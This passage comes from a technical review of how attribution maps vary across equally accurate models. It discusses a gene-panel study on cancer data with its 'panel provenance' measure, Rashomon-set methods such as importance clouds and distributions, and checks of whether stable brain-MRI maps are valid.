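Here F is the class of models (such as all linear models), f_ref is a reference model, and ε is the tolerance. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) uses the most accurate model in the class as the reference and sets the tolerance as a percentage of that model's loss.

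The choice of tolerance can determine how much the maps differ. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.98, the best model has an error of 1. A tolerance of 0.01 admits models that put all the weight on either feature, while a tolerance of 0.0001 admits only models that give each feature between about 45 and 55 percent.

What an average over the set stands for depends on how the maps are spread. Suppose four equally accurate models score two regions.

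| How the models relate | Their maps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| They share one explanation | (5, 1), (5, 1), (4, 2), (4, 2) | (4.5, 1.5) |
| They form two groups | (6, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6), (0, 6) | (3, 3) |
| They spread along a setting | (6, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4), (0, 6) | (3, 3) |

When the models have similar explanations, the average is close to each one. When the explanations form two groups, the average matches neither group. When they vary gradually with a setting, the average depends on which values of the setting the analyst tried. In the last row, the average would be (5, 1) if the analyst had trained only the first two models, and (1, 5) with only the last two. The average alone can't distinguish groups from a gradual spread, since both give (3, 3) here.

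### Ten thousand models of one cancer dataset

Chama Bensmail studied a spread of this kind in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, a December 2025 preprint that had become largely about model settings by its October 2026 revision. The data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples. The models had to distinguish 9,186 tumour samples from 727 normal tissue samples, using the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most.

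The models were logistic regressions, which are linear models for two categories, with an L2 penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero. A smaller value of the setting C makes the penalty stronger. Bensmail tried 100 values of C from 0.001 to 1,000 on each of 100 random splits into training and test data, which gave 10,000 models. Models in the same split differ only because of C, since the training data and C together determine a single best solution. Each model's map is an average over 200 test patients, who are the same for every model in a split and were selected because a separate model's predictions for them were uncertain.

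The models were 98.4 percent accurate on average, compared with about 93 percent for always answering "tumour". Models at the strongly regularised end were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those at the weakly regularised end, and were ahead in 96 of the 100 splits. Bensmail treats differences below one percentage point as negligible, though that is a generous tolerance for models that misclassify only 1.6 percent of samples. Still, few analysts would choose between explanations because of a 0.21-point difference in accuracy.

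The most strongly and most weakly regularised models give high ranks to partly different genes. Their top-50 lists have a Jaccard index of about 0.5, so they share roughly 34 genes. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly regularised models in 73 splits and of the weakly regularised models in none. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

The maps change gradually between the strong-penalty and weak-penalty ends. The average cosine similarity is 0.95 between two maps from the strong-penalty end, 0.88 between two from the weak-penalty end, and still 0.83 between maps from opposite ends. K-means found two clusters in every split with LIME maps, but between two and six with SHAP maps. This disagreement suggests that the maps form a continuum rather than separate groups.

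### How the grid selects the genes

Analysts often try several values of a setting, average the resulting maps and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each drew ten splits and tried ten values of one setting, C, between 0.01 and 10 in each split. They then scaled their 100 maps to equal length and averaged them, keeping the signs. Each analyst's panel was the 50 genes with the largest average scores.

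With LIME, the panel shared an average of 41 genes with the closest of the 100 models behind it. That model typically had a C of about 0.02, although the centre of the grid was 0.32. The simulation then moved a grid of fixed width along the range of C. Eleven genes are characteristic of only the strongest penalties, and four of only the weak ones. The last two columns of the table show how many genes from each group appeared in the panel.

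| Centre of the grid | C of the closest model | Strong-penalty genes reported | Weak-penalty genes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.32 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across seven grid positions and 350 simulated analysts, the centre of the grid had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the C of the closest model. Some of this correlation arises because the closest model always comes from the analyst's own grid. Choosing a model at random from each grid would still give a correlation of about 0.7. The changes in the reported genes are better evidence that the grid matters.

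Those changes could affect which genes a laboratory investigates. After the 25 genes that all parts of the range share were removed, the top-ten lists from grids centred at 0.01 and at 10 had only 2.4 genes in common. The average accuracy of the models in the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points. But few analysts would choose centres that differ by a factor of 1,000. When Bensmail compared two more ordinary grids that differed mainly in width, the top-ten lists shared 7.9 genes after the same removal.

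Even an ordinary grid of C values can miss a reproducible gene. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels from the grid between 0.01 and 10, because only a few of the ten C values favour it. Its signal is unlikely to be noise, since the gene's activity was clearly lower in tumours at 24 of the 30 sites with enough samples and clearly higher at only two.

Keeping the genes that recur across models doesn't solve the problem. Keeping only genes in the top 50 of at least 70 percent of an analyst's models produced a panel of 24 genes. One model contained all 24, but the panel included none of the 11 strong-penalty genes. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent recovered 46 percent of those genes, compared with 36 percent for an average panel of the same length.

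### The largest share found in one model

Bensmail proposes a measure called panel provenance, which is the largest share of the reported panel found in any one model's list:

provenance = max over models i of |P ∩ Tᵢ| / |P|

The provenance of a reported panel is the largest fraction of its features found in any single model's list of top features. If an average panel of 50 genes shares 20, 35 and 41 genes with the lists from three models, its provenance is 41/50 = 0.82. The calculation needs no further training because it uses models the analyst has already fitted.

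The measure is most informative when compared with the overlap between individual models. The table includes Bensmail's reconstruction of a published study of radiation resistance, described below.

| Models | Genes shared by two models | Genes shared by the panel and its closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of penalties, LIME | 31 to 39 of 50, within one end | 41 of 50 |
| Range of penalties, SHAP | 46 to 48 of 50, within one end | 42 of 50 |
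| Refitted radiation study, SHAP | 9 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

With SHAP, the average panel resembles its closest model less than two models from the same end resemble each other. With LIME, it resembles its closest model slightly more than two such models resemble each other, probably because LIME's random sampling adds noise to each model's list. For 43 of the 50 simulated analysts, the panel also combined the characteristic genes of both ends more fully than any of the 100 models they had averaged.

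A high provenance isn't a sign of a representative panel. An analyst who trains one model with an arbitrary C and reports its top genes gets a provenance of 1. The measure also tends to rise with the number of models, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match. It can show that a panel doesn't describe any fitted model, but not that the panel describes most of them. (Bensmail declares patent applications on the framework that includes this measure as a competing interest.)

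### Inverted networks and scattered refits

Bensmail also trained 100 neural networks on each of the 100 splits of the cancer data, changing only the random seed within each split. In 79 splits, clustering the SHAP maps separated out two to seven networks whose maps pointed largely in the opposite direction to the rest. These networks had almost the same accuracy as the others.

The inversion may come from applying SHAP to only one of the networks' two outputs. Each output corresponds to a category, and only the difference between them determines the predicted probability. Adding the same gene-dependent quantity to both outputs would therefore change the SHAP map without changing any prediction. The LIME maps, which explain the predicted probability, show no inverted minority. Applying SHAP to the difference between the outputs would show whether the networks really use the genes in opposite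 ways.

Average similarity can hide such a minority. If 97 of 100 networks have identical maps and three have the exact opposite, the average cosine similarity is still 0.88. A hundred maps that all differ moderately from one another could have the same average similarity. The lowest similarities, or a histogram of all of them, distinguish the two situations. The minority here reduces the average map by only 6 percent, but a researcher who trained a single network would have a 3 percent chance of publishing an inverted map.

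Boosted trees on the same data did share one explanation. When only the seed varied, the explanations of any two models in the same split had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89.

The refitted radiation study is at the other extreme. Lewis and Kemp had trained a classifier to predict from gene activity which tumours resist radiation. Bensmail rebuilt their workflow with 915 tumour samples and 22,835 genes and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The refits predicted moderately well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.1 genes, so the lists contain some common signal.

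The averaged panel of 50 genes shared 23 with its closest refit, and none of the 50 appeared in the top 50 of every refit. This panel comes from the reconstruction and isn't the one Lewis and Kemp published.

Most of the disagreement came from differences between the models. The top-50 lists from two refits had a Jaccard index of 0.11 when both were computed on the same 40 patients. The lists from a single refit had an index of 0.89 when computed on two separate groups of 40 patients. Including more patients would therefore do little to make the refits' lists more similar.

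### How far the gene results apply

Bensmail found the strong dependence on C in one kind of model and one dataset. With an L2 penalty, every model keeps all 1,000 genes, and changing C only redistributes their weights. Penalties that remove genes might produce sudden changes rather than gradual ones, but Bensmail didn't test them. The task was also easy, so many combinations of genes could predict well.

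The models' maps probably differ because the genes are correlated. Replacing the genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated, made the maps nearly identical. This isn't conclusive, because the replacement also discarded the variation outside those components, and the attribution scores were then for components instead of genes.

The boosted trees, trained on the same data, agreed closely, but only their random seeds varied. Their maps might also have differed more across a wider range of settings. DASH, the averaging procedure described earlier, draws its settings at random from a chosen range, so that range could influence its result much as the grid does here. Neural networks for brain scans often use weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty, but we can't tell from the gene results whether changing it would move relevance from one brain region to another.

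### Alternatives to one average

Several methods describe the whole set of good models instead of averaging them. Suppose three equally accurate models assign the following importance to features A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The average ranks A first, although A is the least important feature in model 3.

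Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature. They replace each person's value for the feature with someone else's, calculate the loss over all such replacements, and divide it by the original loss. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is close to 1, researchers can drop the feature with little increase in loss. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it.

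In the example, using the scores in place of reliance, the ranges are 1 to 6 for A, 3 to 5 for B, and 1 to 4 for C. The ranges show that A isn't essential, but the average doesn't. Fisher and colleagues find the limits by optimisation, so their range can include models that ordinary training would never produce, and a range from ten retrained networks will usually be narrower. Fisher and colleagues had no general way to calculate the full range for neural networks.

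The range can change with the sample of people. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 cases. The Rashomon set contained ten models in some samples and over 10,000 in others. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. A researcher with the first sample would conclude that good models can work without the feature, while a researcher with the second would conclude that they all depend on it.

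*Clouds.* A variable importance cloud keeps each model's importance values together. In the example it consists of the points (6, 3, 1), (5, 3, 2) and (1, 5, 4), which show that B and C become more important when A becomes less so. Separate ranges lose this information. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin approximate the cloud in four steps:

1. Find the model with the lowest loss.
2. Draw random weights around it and discard those whose loss exceeds the tolerance.
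3. Fit an ellipsoid to the remaining weights, draw new ones from a slightly larger ellipsoid, and again discard those that predict too poorly.
4. Repeat the third step until the boundary settles, then calculate the importance of every feature for the surviving models.

Each plot of the cloud shows two features. A downward slope indicates that the features can substitute for each other. With 100 brain regions there would be 4,950 plots, so the method suits a short list of regions better than a whole brain. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, extend the idea to Shapley values and pool them across good models.

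*Distributions.* The Rashomon Importance Distribution of Donnelly and colleagues takes account of both the choice of model and the sample. They draw many bootstrap samples, find all the good models for each one, and calculate the share of those models in which a feature's importance is at most k. They then average these shares over the samples:

RID(k) = average over samples of (good models with importance ≤ k) / (all good models)

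Each bootstrap sample has equal weight, however many good models it has. Suppose all three models in the example are good in one sample, but only models 1 and 2 are good in another, and the scores are the same in both. A's importance is at least 5 in two thirds of the good models in the first sample and in all of them in the second. The distribution averages these proportions, so the probability that A's importance is at least 5 is 0.83.

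*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that replacing a single observation can change an importance estimate, and recommends this distribution as a much more stable alternative. As with any bootstrap, its stability is limited because resampling adds no new people. Interpreting the distribution as a property of the data also requires assuming that models whose losses approach those of the true process also approach its importance values. With highly correlated features, this may hold only when the losses are extremely close, as in the example with a correlation of 0.98.

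Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in human T cells. They found a possible link to LINC00486, a gene that earlier HIV research hadn't examined. The method relies on software that can list every good model, which existed for sparse decision trees but not for the networks used on brain scans.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the statements about importance that hold in all good models. Its method compares each pair of features in every model and leaves the pair unordered if any two models rank it differently, which produces a partial order. In the example, B is more important than C in all three models, so that ordering is kept. A researcher looking only at the ranges of B and C would miss it, because the ranges overlap. A has no fixed place relative to either feature.

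Agreement among a few models is weaker evidence than agreement throughout the Rashomon set. If 99 percent of good models put two features in the same order, ten randomly chosen models will all agree 90 percent of the time, but 100 models will all agree only 37 percent of the time. Increasing the tolerance for including models in the set can only reduce the number of feature orderings they all share, and a very large tolerance may leave none.

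For brain networks, a practical approximation is to retrain the network many times and report the average alongside the range of each region's attribution across the retrained networks and the share of networks that support each important comparison. This describes the models that the chosen training procedure tends to produce, so it is relevant to judging whether another team using that procedure would get the same map.

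### When an average needs no matching model

An average doesn't have to equal any of the values behind it. If three thermometers in a room read 19.4, 19.8 and 20.5 degrees, their average of 19.9 matches none of them but may well be the best estimate of the temperature. If each model is a noisy measurement of which genes are related to cancer, it doesn't matter whether any single model contains the whole panel. Bensmail also regards averaging as the right procedure when the models share one explanation.

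This defence works only if the models measure the same thing and their errors tend to cancel. Models that differ in their random seeds often meet this condition, because no seed is more correct than another. Models with different penalties may not, because a stronger penalty moves the weights towards each gene's own association with cancer, while under a weak penalty a gene's weight depends more on what it adds to the other genes. Both are properties of the data, but they are different quantities, and how much each contributes to the average depends on which penalties are in the grid.

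The genes fit this explanation. Ten of the 12 genes most characteristic of strong penalties differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at more than half of the 30 sites, compared with only five of the 12 weak-penalty genes.

In the radiation study, the defence is more plausible, but 20 refits are too few to support it. The low provenance shows that the panel doesn't describe how any refit makes its predictions. It is weaker evidence against a link between the genes and radiation resistance, because an average can recover a faint signal that every single refit largely misses. But the refits' signed maps had an average cosine similarity of only 0.018. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two averages of 20 such maps would have a similarity of about 0.27, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 500 refits per average. Even a similarity of 0.9 would show only that the result is stable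 within these 915 samples.

If an average map is supposed to explain a model, the researcher can sometimes build a model that matches it. For logistic regressions with SHAP maps of the same patients and the same background data, a weighted average of the maps is the map of a logistic regression whose coefficients are averaged with the same weights. That model's logistic loss can't exceed the weighted average of the original models' losses. The simulated analysts averaged over splits with different patients, so their panels don't correspond exactly to such a model. Within one split, an analyst could build the model and measure its accuracy in seconds. This method doesn't work for averages of absolute SHAP values.

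When a setting changes what the models measure, analysts can report a separate average over seeds and samples for each value. In the cancer data, a grid centred on strong penalties included HMGCS2 in more than 80 percent of panels, while the wider grid never did.

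## Whether a stable map is a correct one

Suppose a population map for Alzheimer's disease has passed all the earlier checks. New patients and newly trained networks produce nearly the same map, and it closely matches several of the networks behind it. A reader who takes it as a finding about the disease is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The map recurs across samples of people and training runs.
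2. It is therefore not an accident of one sample or run.
3. It therefore shows what the networks use.
4. It therefore shows how the disease affects the brain.

A map that recurs across separate people and separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident. Showing that it describes the networks accurately, and that the networks detect the disease, requires separate evidence. A program that returned the same drawing of a hippocampus for every network would produce perfectly stable maps with no information about any network. And if all the networks recognise patients by the scanner, even a faithful map will show the scanner's effect on the image rather than the disease's effect on the brain.

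*Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) likewise separates two requirements, that attribution scores capture valid signals and that they not vary with factors unrelated to the disorder. Researchers can test for unwanted variation by, for example, changing the size of a network's hidden layers. Validity is harder to test because psychiatric disorders often lack a ground truth, so researchers may be tempted to measure stability instead.

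### Maps that barely depend on the model

A map that mostly traces the edges in an image will recur in every run, because the edges stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in 2018. One compares a trained network's maps with those of a network with random weights, and the other compares them with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly differ, they can't reveal much about what the trained network learned.

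In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran both tests on networks that recognise what a person is doing or feeling from functional MRI. The data came from 44 people moving their hands, feet or tongue, 44 people looking at pictures of faces, places, tools or body parts, and 58 people who felt heat on the forearm or looked at photos of an ex-partner or a friend. For the shuffled labels, they trained the networks for a very long time, until the networks had memorised 76 to 95 percent of the false labels.

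The maps of four of the nine methods changed most in both tests: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM (which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) and DeepLIFT SHAP (which averages DeepLIFT over many reference inputs). The maps of LRP, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad depended less on the weights and labels. For Gradient × Input, this is partly because the method multiplies every network's gradient by the same scan.

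The good result for guided backpropagation is surprising because, in the analysis mentioned earlier, its maps didn't depend on the higher layers or the labels. The two results for the weights may be compatible, because Thomas and colleagues randomised the whole network, including the lower layers, but the results for the labels conflict. The networks in the brain study had only three or four convolutional layers, which may be part of the explanation. A method that passes the tests on one kind of network may fail on another, so researchers should repeat the tests on their own networks.

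Passing both tests isn't enough either. A method that returned random numbers would pass, since its maps of the trained and the random network would be unrelated. To rule this out, researchers can check that trained networks agree with each other more than they agree with an untrained one. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports such a comparison for networks that classify texts, using the Jaccard index of the top quarter of words. With ordinary training, four networks with different starting weights had an average index of 0.36 with each other and 0.20 with an untrained network. Random choices would give about 0.14, so most of the agreement beyond chance came from what the networks had learned. With the paper's own training procedure, agreement between trained networks rose to 0.49, while agreement with the untrained network stayed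 at about 0.20.

These tests show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it highlights the right place. To find out, Siegel and colleagues gave networks tasks whose answer lay in a known part of the brain, using scans from 45,760 people in the UK Biobank. An ordinary measurement, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus deep in the brain, varies with head size, age and scanner, so a network could estimate it from other regions. To prevent this, the team summarised many other measurements by their principal components, subtracted what these components predicted, and trained networks to predict the rest. When the team removed the target region from the images, the networks' predictions became almost worthless. Any relevance outside the region was therefore an error of the attribution method, not a shortcut the network had found.

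LRP with its usual rules highlighted large areas that had nothing to do with the task, often on both sides of the brain. It seemed to respond to strong contrasts, such as those around the ventricles and the brain stem. GradCAM often missed the target region, while SmoothGrad found it consistently. On ordinary photographs, however, LRP and GradCAM did well and SmoothGrad did less well. LRP's errors also appeared in maps averaged over people, so a larger sample would not have removed them. Because the ventricles are in much the same place in everyone, assigning relevance to their edges would make a population map more stable but less accurate.

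Most studies have no such ground truth. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* measures how much attribution maps change when a photograph becomes slightly brighter or blurrier. The study had no independently verified lesion outlines, so it treats high stability only as robustness to those changes, and explicitly not as evidence that the map locates the lesion. This caution is especially useful because the stability score averages (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, so two unrelated maps would score 0.5, which looks like moderate stability.

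### Confounds that every model shares

Even when a map correctly describes the networks, they may all be relying on the same confound. Suppose 80 percent of the patients in a dataset were scanned on scanner A and 80 percent of the healthy people on scanner B. A network that recognises only the scanner will be 80 percent accurate. Every random split of the data keeps roughly the same mix, so every retrained network can learn the same shortcut, and the population map will highlight the regions where the two scanners' images differ. In a hospital that scans everyone on one machine, this network would give everybody the same diagnosis.

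Head size can work in the same way. If the proportion of men is higher among patients than among healthy people, networks can gain some accuracy from men's larger average head size. Thomas and colleagues describe networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital system and department, and how common pneumonia was in each. The source tag on the horse photographs was a similar shortcut. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that up to half of model explanations in realistic settings may reflect spurious associations, though the share will depend heavily on how researchers collected the data.

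Networks with different architectures can also learn the same peculiarities of a dataset. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network to tell women's brains from men's, using 34,918 people from three UK Biobank centres. On 12,472 people from a fourth centre, all three networks were almost perfect, with areas under the ROC curve that round to 1.00. On three outside datasets, the areas fell to between 0.67 and 0.91. The best network's average error in predicting age also roughly doubled, from 2.7 years to between 5.0 and 5.8.

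The drop suggests that the networks had partly adapted to features specific to UK Biobank, whose centres use the same scanner type and imaging sequence. It doesn't prove that a confound shaped their attribution maps, because lower image quality or different participants could also reduce accuracy. But a stability check that retrained networks within UK Biobank, or tested them at its fourth centre, would have missed the problem.

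Training on separately collected data helps only with confounds that differ between the datasets. Patients with some conditions may move more in the scanner than healthy people wherever the study takes place, so a map of motion effects could recur in each dataset. Thomas and colleagues mention the suggestion that supposed disease markers could come from head motion. Researchers can test for this by comparing patients with healthy people who moved as much, and checking whether the model is still accurate and still gives a similar map.

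### Regions that only cancel noise

A region can also be important to a network without being related to the disease. Siegel and colleagues warn about such features, known as suppressor variables. Two variables are enough to show how they work. Let

x₁ = s + h and x₂ = h

where x₁ is the volume of the hippocampus, s is the effect of the disease on it, and h is the effect of head size. The volume x₂ belongs to a region that the disease leaves alone, so it depends only on head size. Suppose s and h are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the network has to predict s. The best model is

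prediction = x₁ − x₂

because subtracting x₂ removes the effect of head size. Using only x₁, a linear model could explain just half of the variance in s. With both, it explains all of it.

For a person with s = −2 and h = 1, the volumes are −1 and 1, and Gradient × Input gives both regions a score of −1. Half the evidence for the disease therefore appears to come from the second region, which is healthy. If the volumes are normally distributed, that region receives 41 percent of the average absolute attribution, although its volume is uncorrelated with the disease.

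More data and more training runs can't correct this. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, retraining could move weight from one to the other with hardly any loss of accuracy. Here no other linear model predicts as well, so every well-trained one will have weights close to 1 and −1, and the map will be very stable. Faithfulness tests will also confirm the map. Replacing x₂ with its average raises the expected squared error from 0 to 1, so the model does depend on the healthy region.

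A different calculation reveals the problem. Multiplying a linear model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives each feature's covariance with the prediction. In the example,

x₁: 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1

x₂: 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

Researchers can correlate each region's volume with a deep network's predictions across people. Juglan and colleagues did this for 139 measurements of grey matter, alongside their Gradient × Input maps. Such correlations also pick out regions that the network doesn't use but that shrink together with the ones it does, so they complement an attribution map but can't replace it. They also don't remove confounds, since a region that differs between scanners will correlate with the predictions of a network whose predictions depend on the scanner.

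### Comparing maps with outside evidence

Networks may also leave out regions that the disease affects. Suppose 100 voxels carry the same signal and a network uses ten of them. A faithful map highlights those ten, while a study that tests each voxel separately finds all 100. The Dice overlap between the two maps is only 0.18, although neither contains a mistake. Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021), in *ICAM-reg*, point out that describing a disease accurately requires all the features that distinguish it, while a classifier needs only some of them.

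Thomas and colleagues tested how much this matters for population maps. For each of their three datasets, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and different splits between training and validation data. The networks recognised the mental states of new people with average accuracies of 78 to 96 percent. The team combined the attribution maps across people and networks, then compared the group maps with a standard analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel for a change in activity during the task. They also compared them with a map from NeuroQuery, a tool that uses 13,459 published studies to predict where brain activity should occur. To measure faithfulness, they counted how many of the highest-scoring voxels they had to set to zero before accuracy fell to chance.

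The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM agreed better with the references than the other five methods, which included LRP and Integrated Gradients, but were less faithful. For pictures of faces, most methods highlighted an area known to respond to faces, but these four also picked up much of the other activity that the standard analysis had found. Thomas and colleagues attribute this difference to redundancy, with the more faithful methods showing the voxels that the network relied on and the four gradient methods showing a broader set to which its output is sensitive.

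The maps generally varied little across the ten networks, so the researchers couldn't have used stability to tell which methods were faithful or which ones matched the outside evidence.

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for understanding the network and guided backpropagation for understanding the brain. The advice about the brain is harder to defend. If researchers choose a method because its maps resemble a standard voxel-by-voxel analysis, that resemblance is not independent evidence for the method's later maps. And if they want to find every voxel related to the task, the standard analysis already does that without a network. Thomas and colleagues partly accept this, since they advise researchers to compare every explanation with standard analyses and consider whether a simpler model would be enough.

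A reference is less independent if it comes from the same scans, because it shares their faults. Hofmann and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both set regional measurements beside their relevance maps, which helps to explain what a network has detected. But if one scanner makes the cortex look thinner, the measured thickness and the attribution map may both show an effect that doesn't exist. Published studies are more independent, though they may contain the same confounds. Siegel and colleagues compared 17 markers of ageing from a meta-analysis with maps from networks that predict age. SmoothGrad maps overlapped strongly with these markers, but the team calls this a plausibility check because nobody knows exactly which regions the networks should use.

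A control map that should not match the published findings would also help. In a study of dementia, the researcher could train a second set of networks to predict the sex of the same people, and compare the maps from those networks with the same meta-analysis. If the dementia map matches the meta-analysis no better than the sex map does, the agreement probably comes from general anatomy or from the attribution method.

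Repeated scans of one person avoid some of these problems. If a patient had mild cognitive impairment at the first scan and Alzheimer's disease at the second, subtracting one scan from the other shows where the brain changed. An adult's head size hardly changes, so it has little effect on the result. Ordinary ageing and a change of scanner do affect it, but healthy people scanned over the same period can provide an estimate of both effects. Munroe and colleagues reproduce images that show several methods' attribution maps for these two conditions next to a "real disease map". A map of change is still an imperfect reference for a network that separates patients from healthy people, because much of the damage may predate the first scan.

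### Which methods come out best

The ranking of methods depends on what researchers test. In the table, the results for retraining come from Eitel and Ritter, those for known signals from Siegel and colleagues, and those for the other two properties from Thomas and colleagues.

| Method | Stability under retraining | Finding a known signal | Faithfulness | Match with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
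| LRP | Highest of four methods | Poor | Good | Weaker |
| Gradient × Input | Lowest overlap of top regions | Good | Good | Weaker |
| SmoothGrad | Not tested | Best | Weaker | Good |

The studies used different networks, tasks and versions of LRP, so the rows aren't a fair comparison. For example, Gradient × Input is equivalent to the simplest LRP rule, and Siegel and colleagues take its good performance as a sign that the problem is with the usual LRP rules rather than LRP itself. Still, the method that did best under retraining did poorly on scans with a known signal.

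Studies also disagree about SmoothGrad. In *XIME3D*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared ten methods on three-dimensional medical images in more than 300 configurations. Integrated Gradients and a related method gave the explanations that were most consistent and most closely tied to the model, while SmoothGrad was less sensitive to the model's behaviour. This agrees with the randomisation tests on brain activity but is harder to reconcile with SmoothGrad's success in locating known signals. Both results could be correct, because a method might find the right region and still respond only weakly to differences between networks.

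Chakroborty (2026) concludes in *Beyond Accuracy*, a thesis on Alzheimer's scans, that no single measure is enough to evaluate explanations and that common validation methods can be misleading.

### The case for stability as evidence

The strongest evidence for stability comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (June 2026). It assesses seven measures of explanation quality on eight attribution methods, using scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, two prediction tasks and several network architectures. One of the measures is robustness, which the paper defines as the stability of explanations across random starting weights.

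The study compared the measures with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-based morphometry (local amounts of tissue), associations with regional volumes, and the judgement of expert radiologists. Many widely used measures barely correlated with this evidence, and several measures often reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the explanation. Only robustness consistently aligned strongly with all three and separated the attribution method's quality from the effect of the architecture. The study concludes that robustness is a better proxy for clinical validity than the other measures.

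This result is useful for choosing between methods, since retraining a network is cheaper than asking radiologists to rate maps. But it implies only that more stable methods tend to give maps that match clinical evidence better, so a very stable method could still give poor maps. With only eight methods, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant if each method counted as one independent observation. Tissue maps and volumes also come from brain scans, so they can share confounds with the networks.

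*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) also objects to judging methods by retraining, because the retrained networks may really use different regions. Researchers can also gain stability by accepting a model that performs worse. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* reports that Tian and colleagues found a trade-off between the reliability of feature weights and performance in models that predict cognition. In the tabular experiments described earlier, however, accuracy and stability were mostly unrelated.

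A formula that psychologists use for unreliable tests explains why stability and validity can nevertheless go together. Suppose each map consists of a recurring part and independent noise, and two such maps have a correlation of r. A single map's expected correlation with the true pattern of the disease is then about

√r · c

where c is the correlation between the recurring part and the true pattern. Since c can't exceed 1, the correlation with the truth can't be expected to exceed √r.

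| Correlation between two maps | Highest expected correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 |

Suppose one method has an r of 0.81, another has an r of 0.36, and c is 0.7 for both. Their maps' correlations with the true pattern are 0.63 and 0.42, so the more stable method is also more valid. This may be what happened in the UK Biobank study, if the methods differed mainly in how noisy they were. But if the stable method mostly traces edges and its c is only 0.3, its correlation with the true pattern drops to 0.27, and the noisier method is the better choice.

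The ceiling applies to the map that a study publishes. In the refitted radiation study, the maps of two refits had an average similarity of 0.018, so a single refit's map could be expected to correlate at most about 0.13 with any outside pattern. For the average of 20 refits, with an expected similarity of 0.27, the ceiling is 0.52. Like agreement, the ceiling can be higher for regions than for voxels, and it looks higher than it is if the two maps share training data or test subjects.

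Low stability is therefore a good reason not to read a map as a finding at that level of detail. High stability only raises the maximum possible correlation between the map and the disease. With an r of 0.95, that correlation could be 0.97 or zero, depending on whether the recurring part of the map comes from the disease or from the scanner, head size or the edges of the ventricles.
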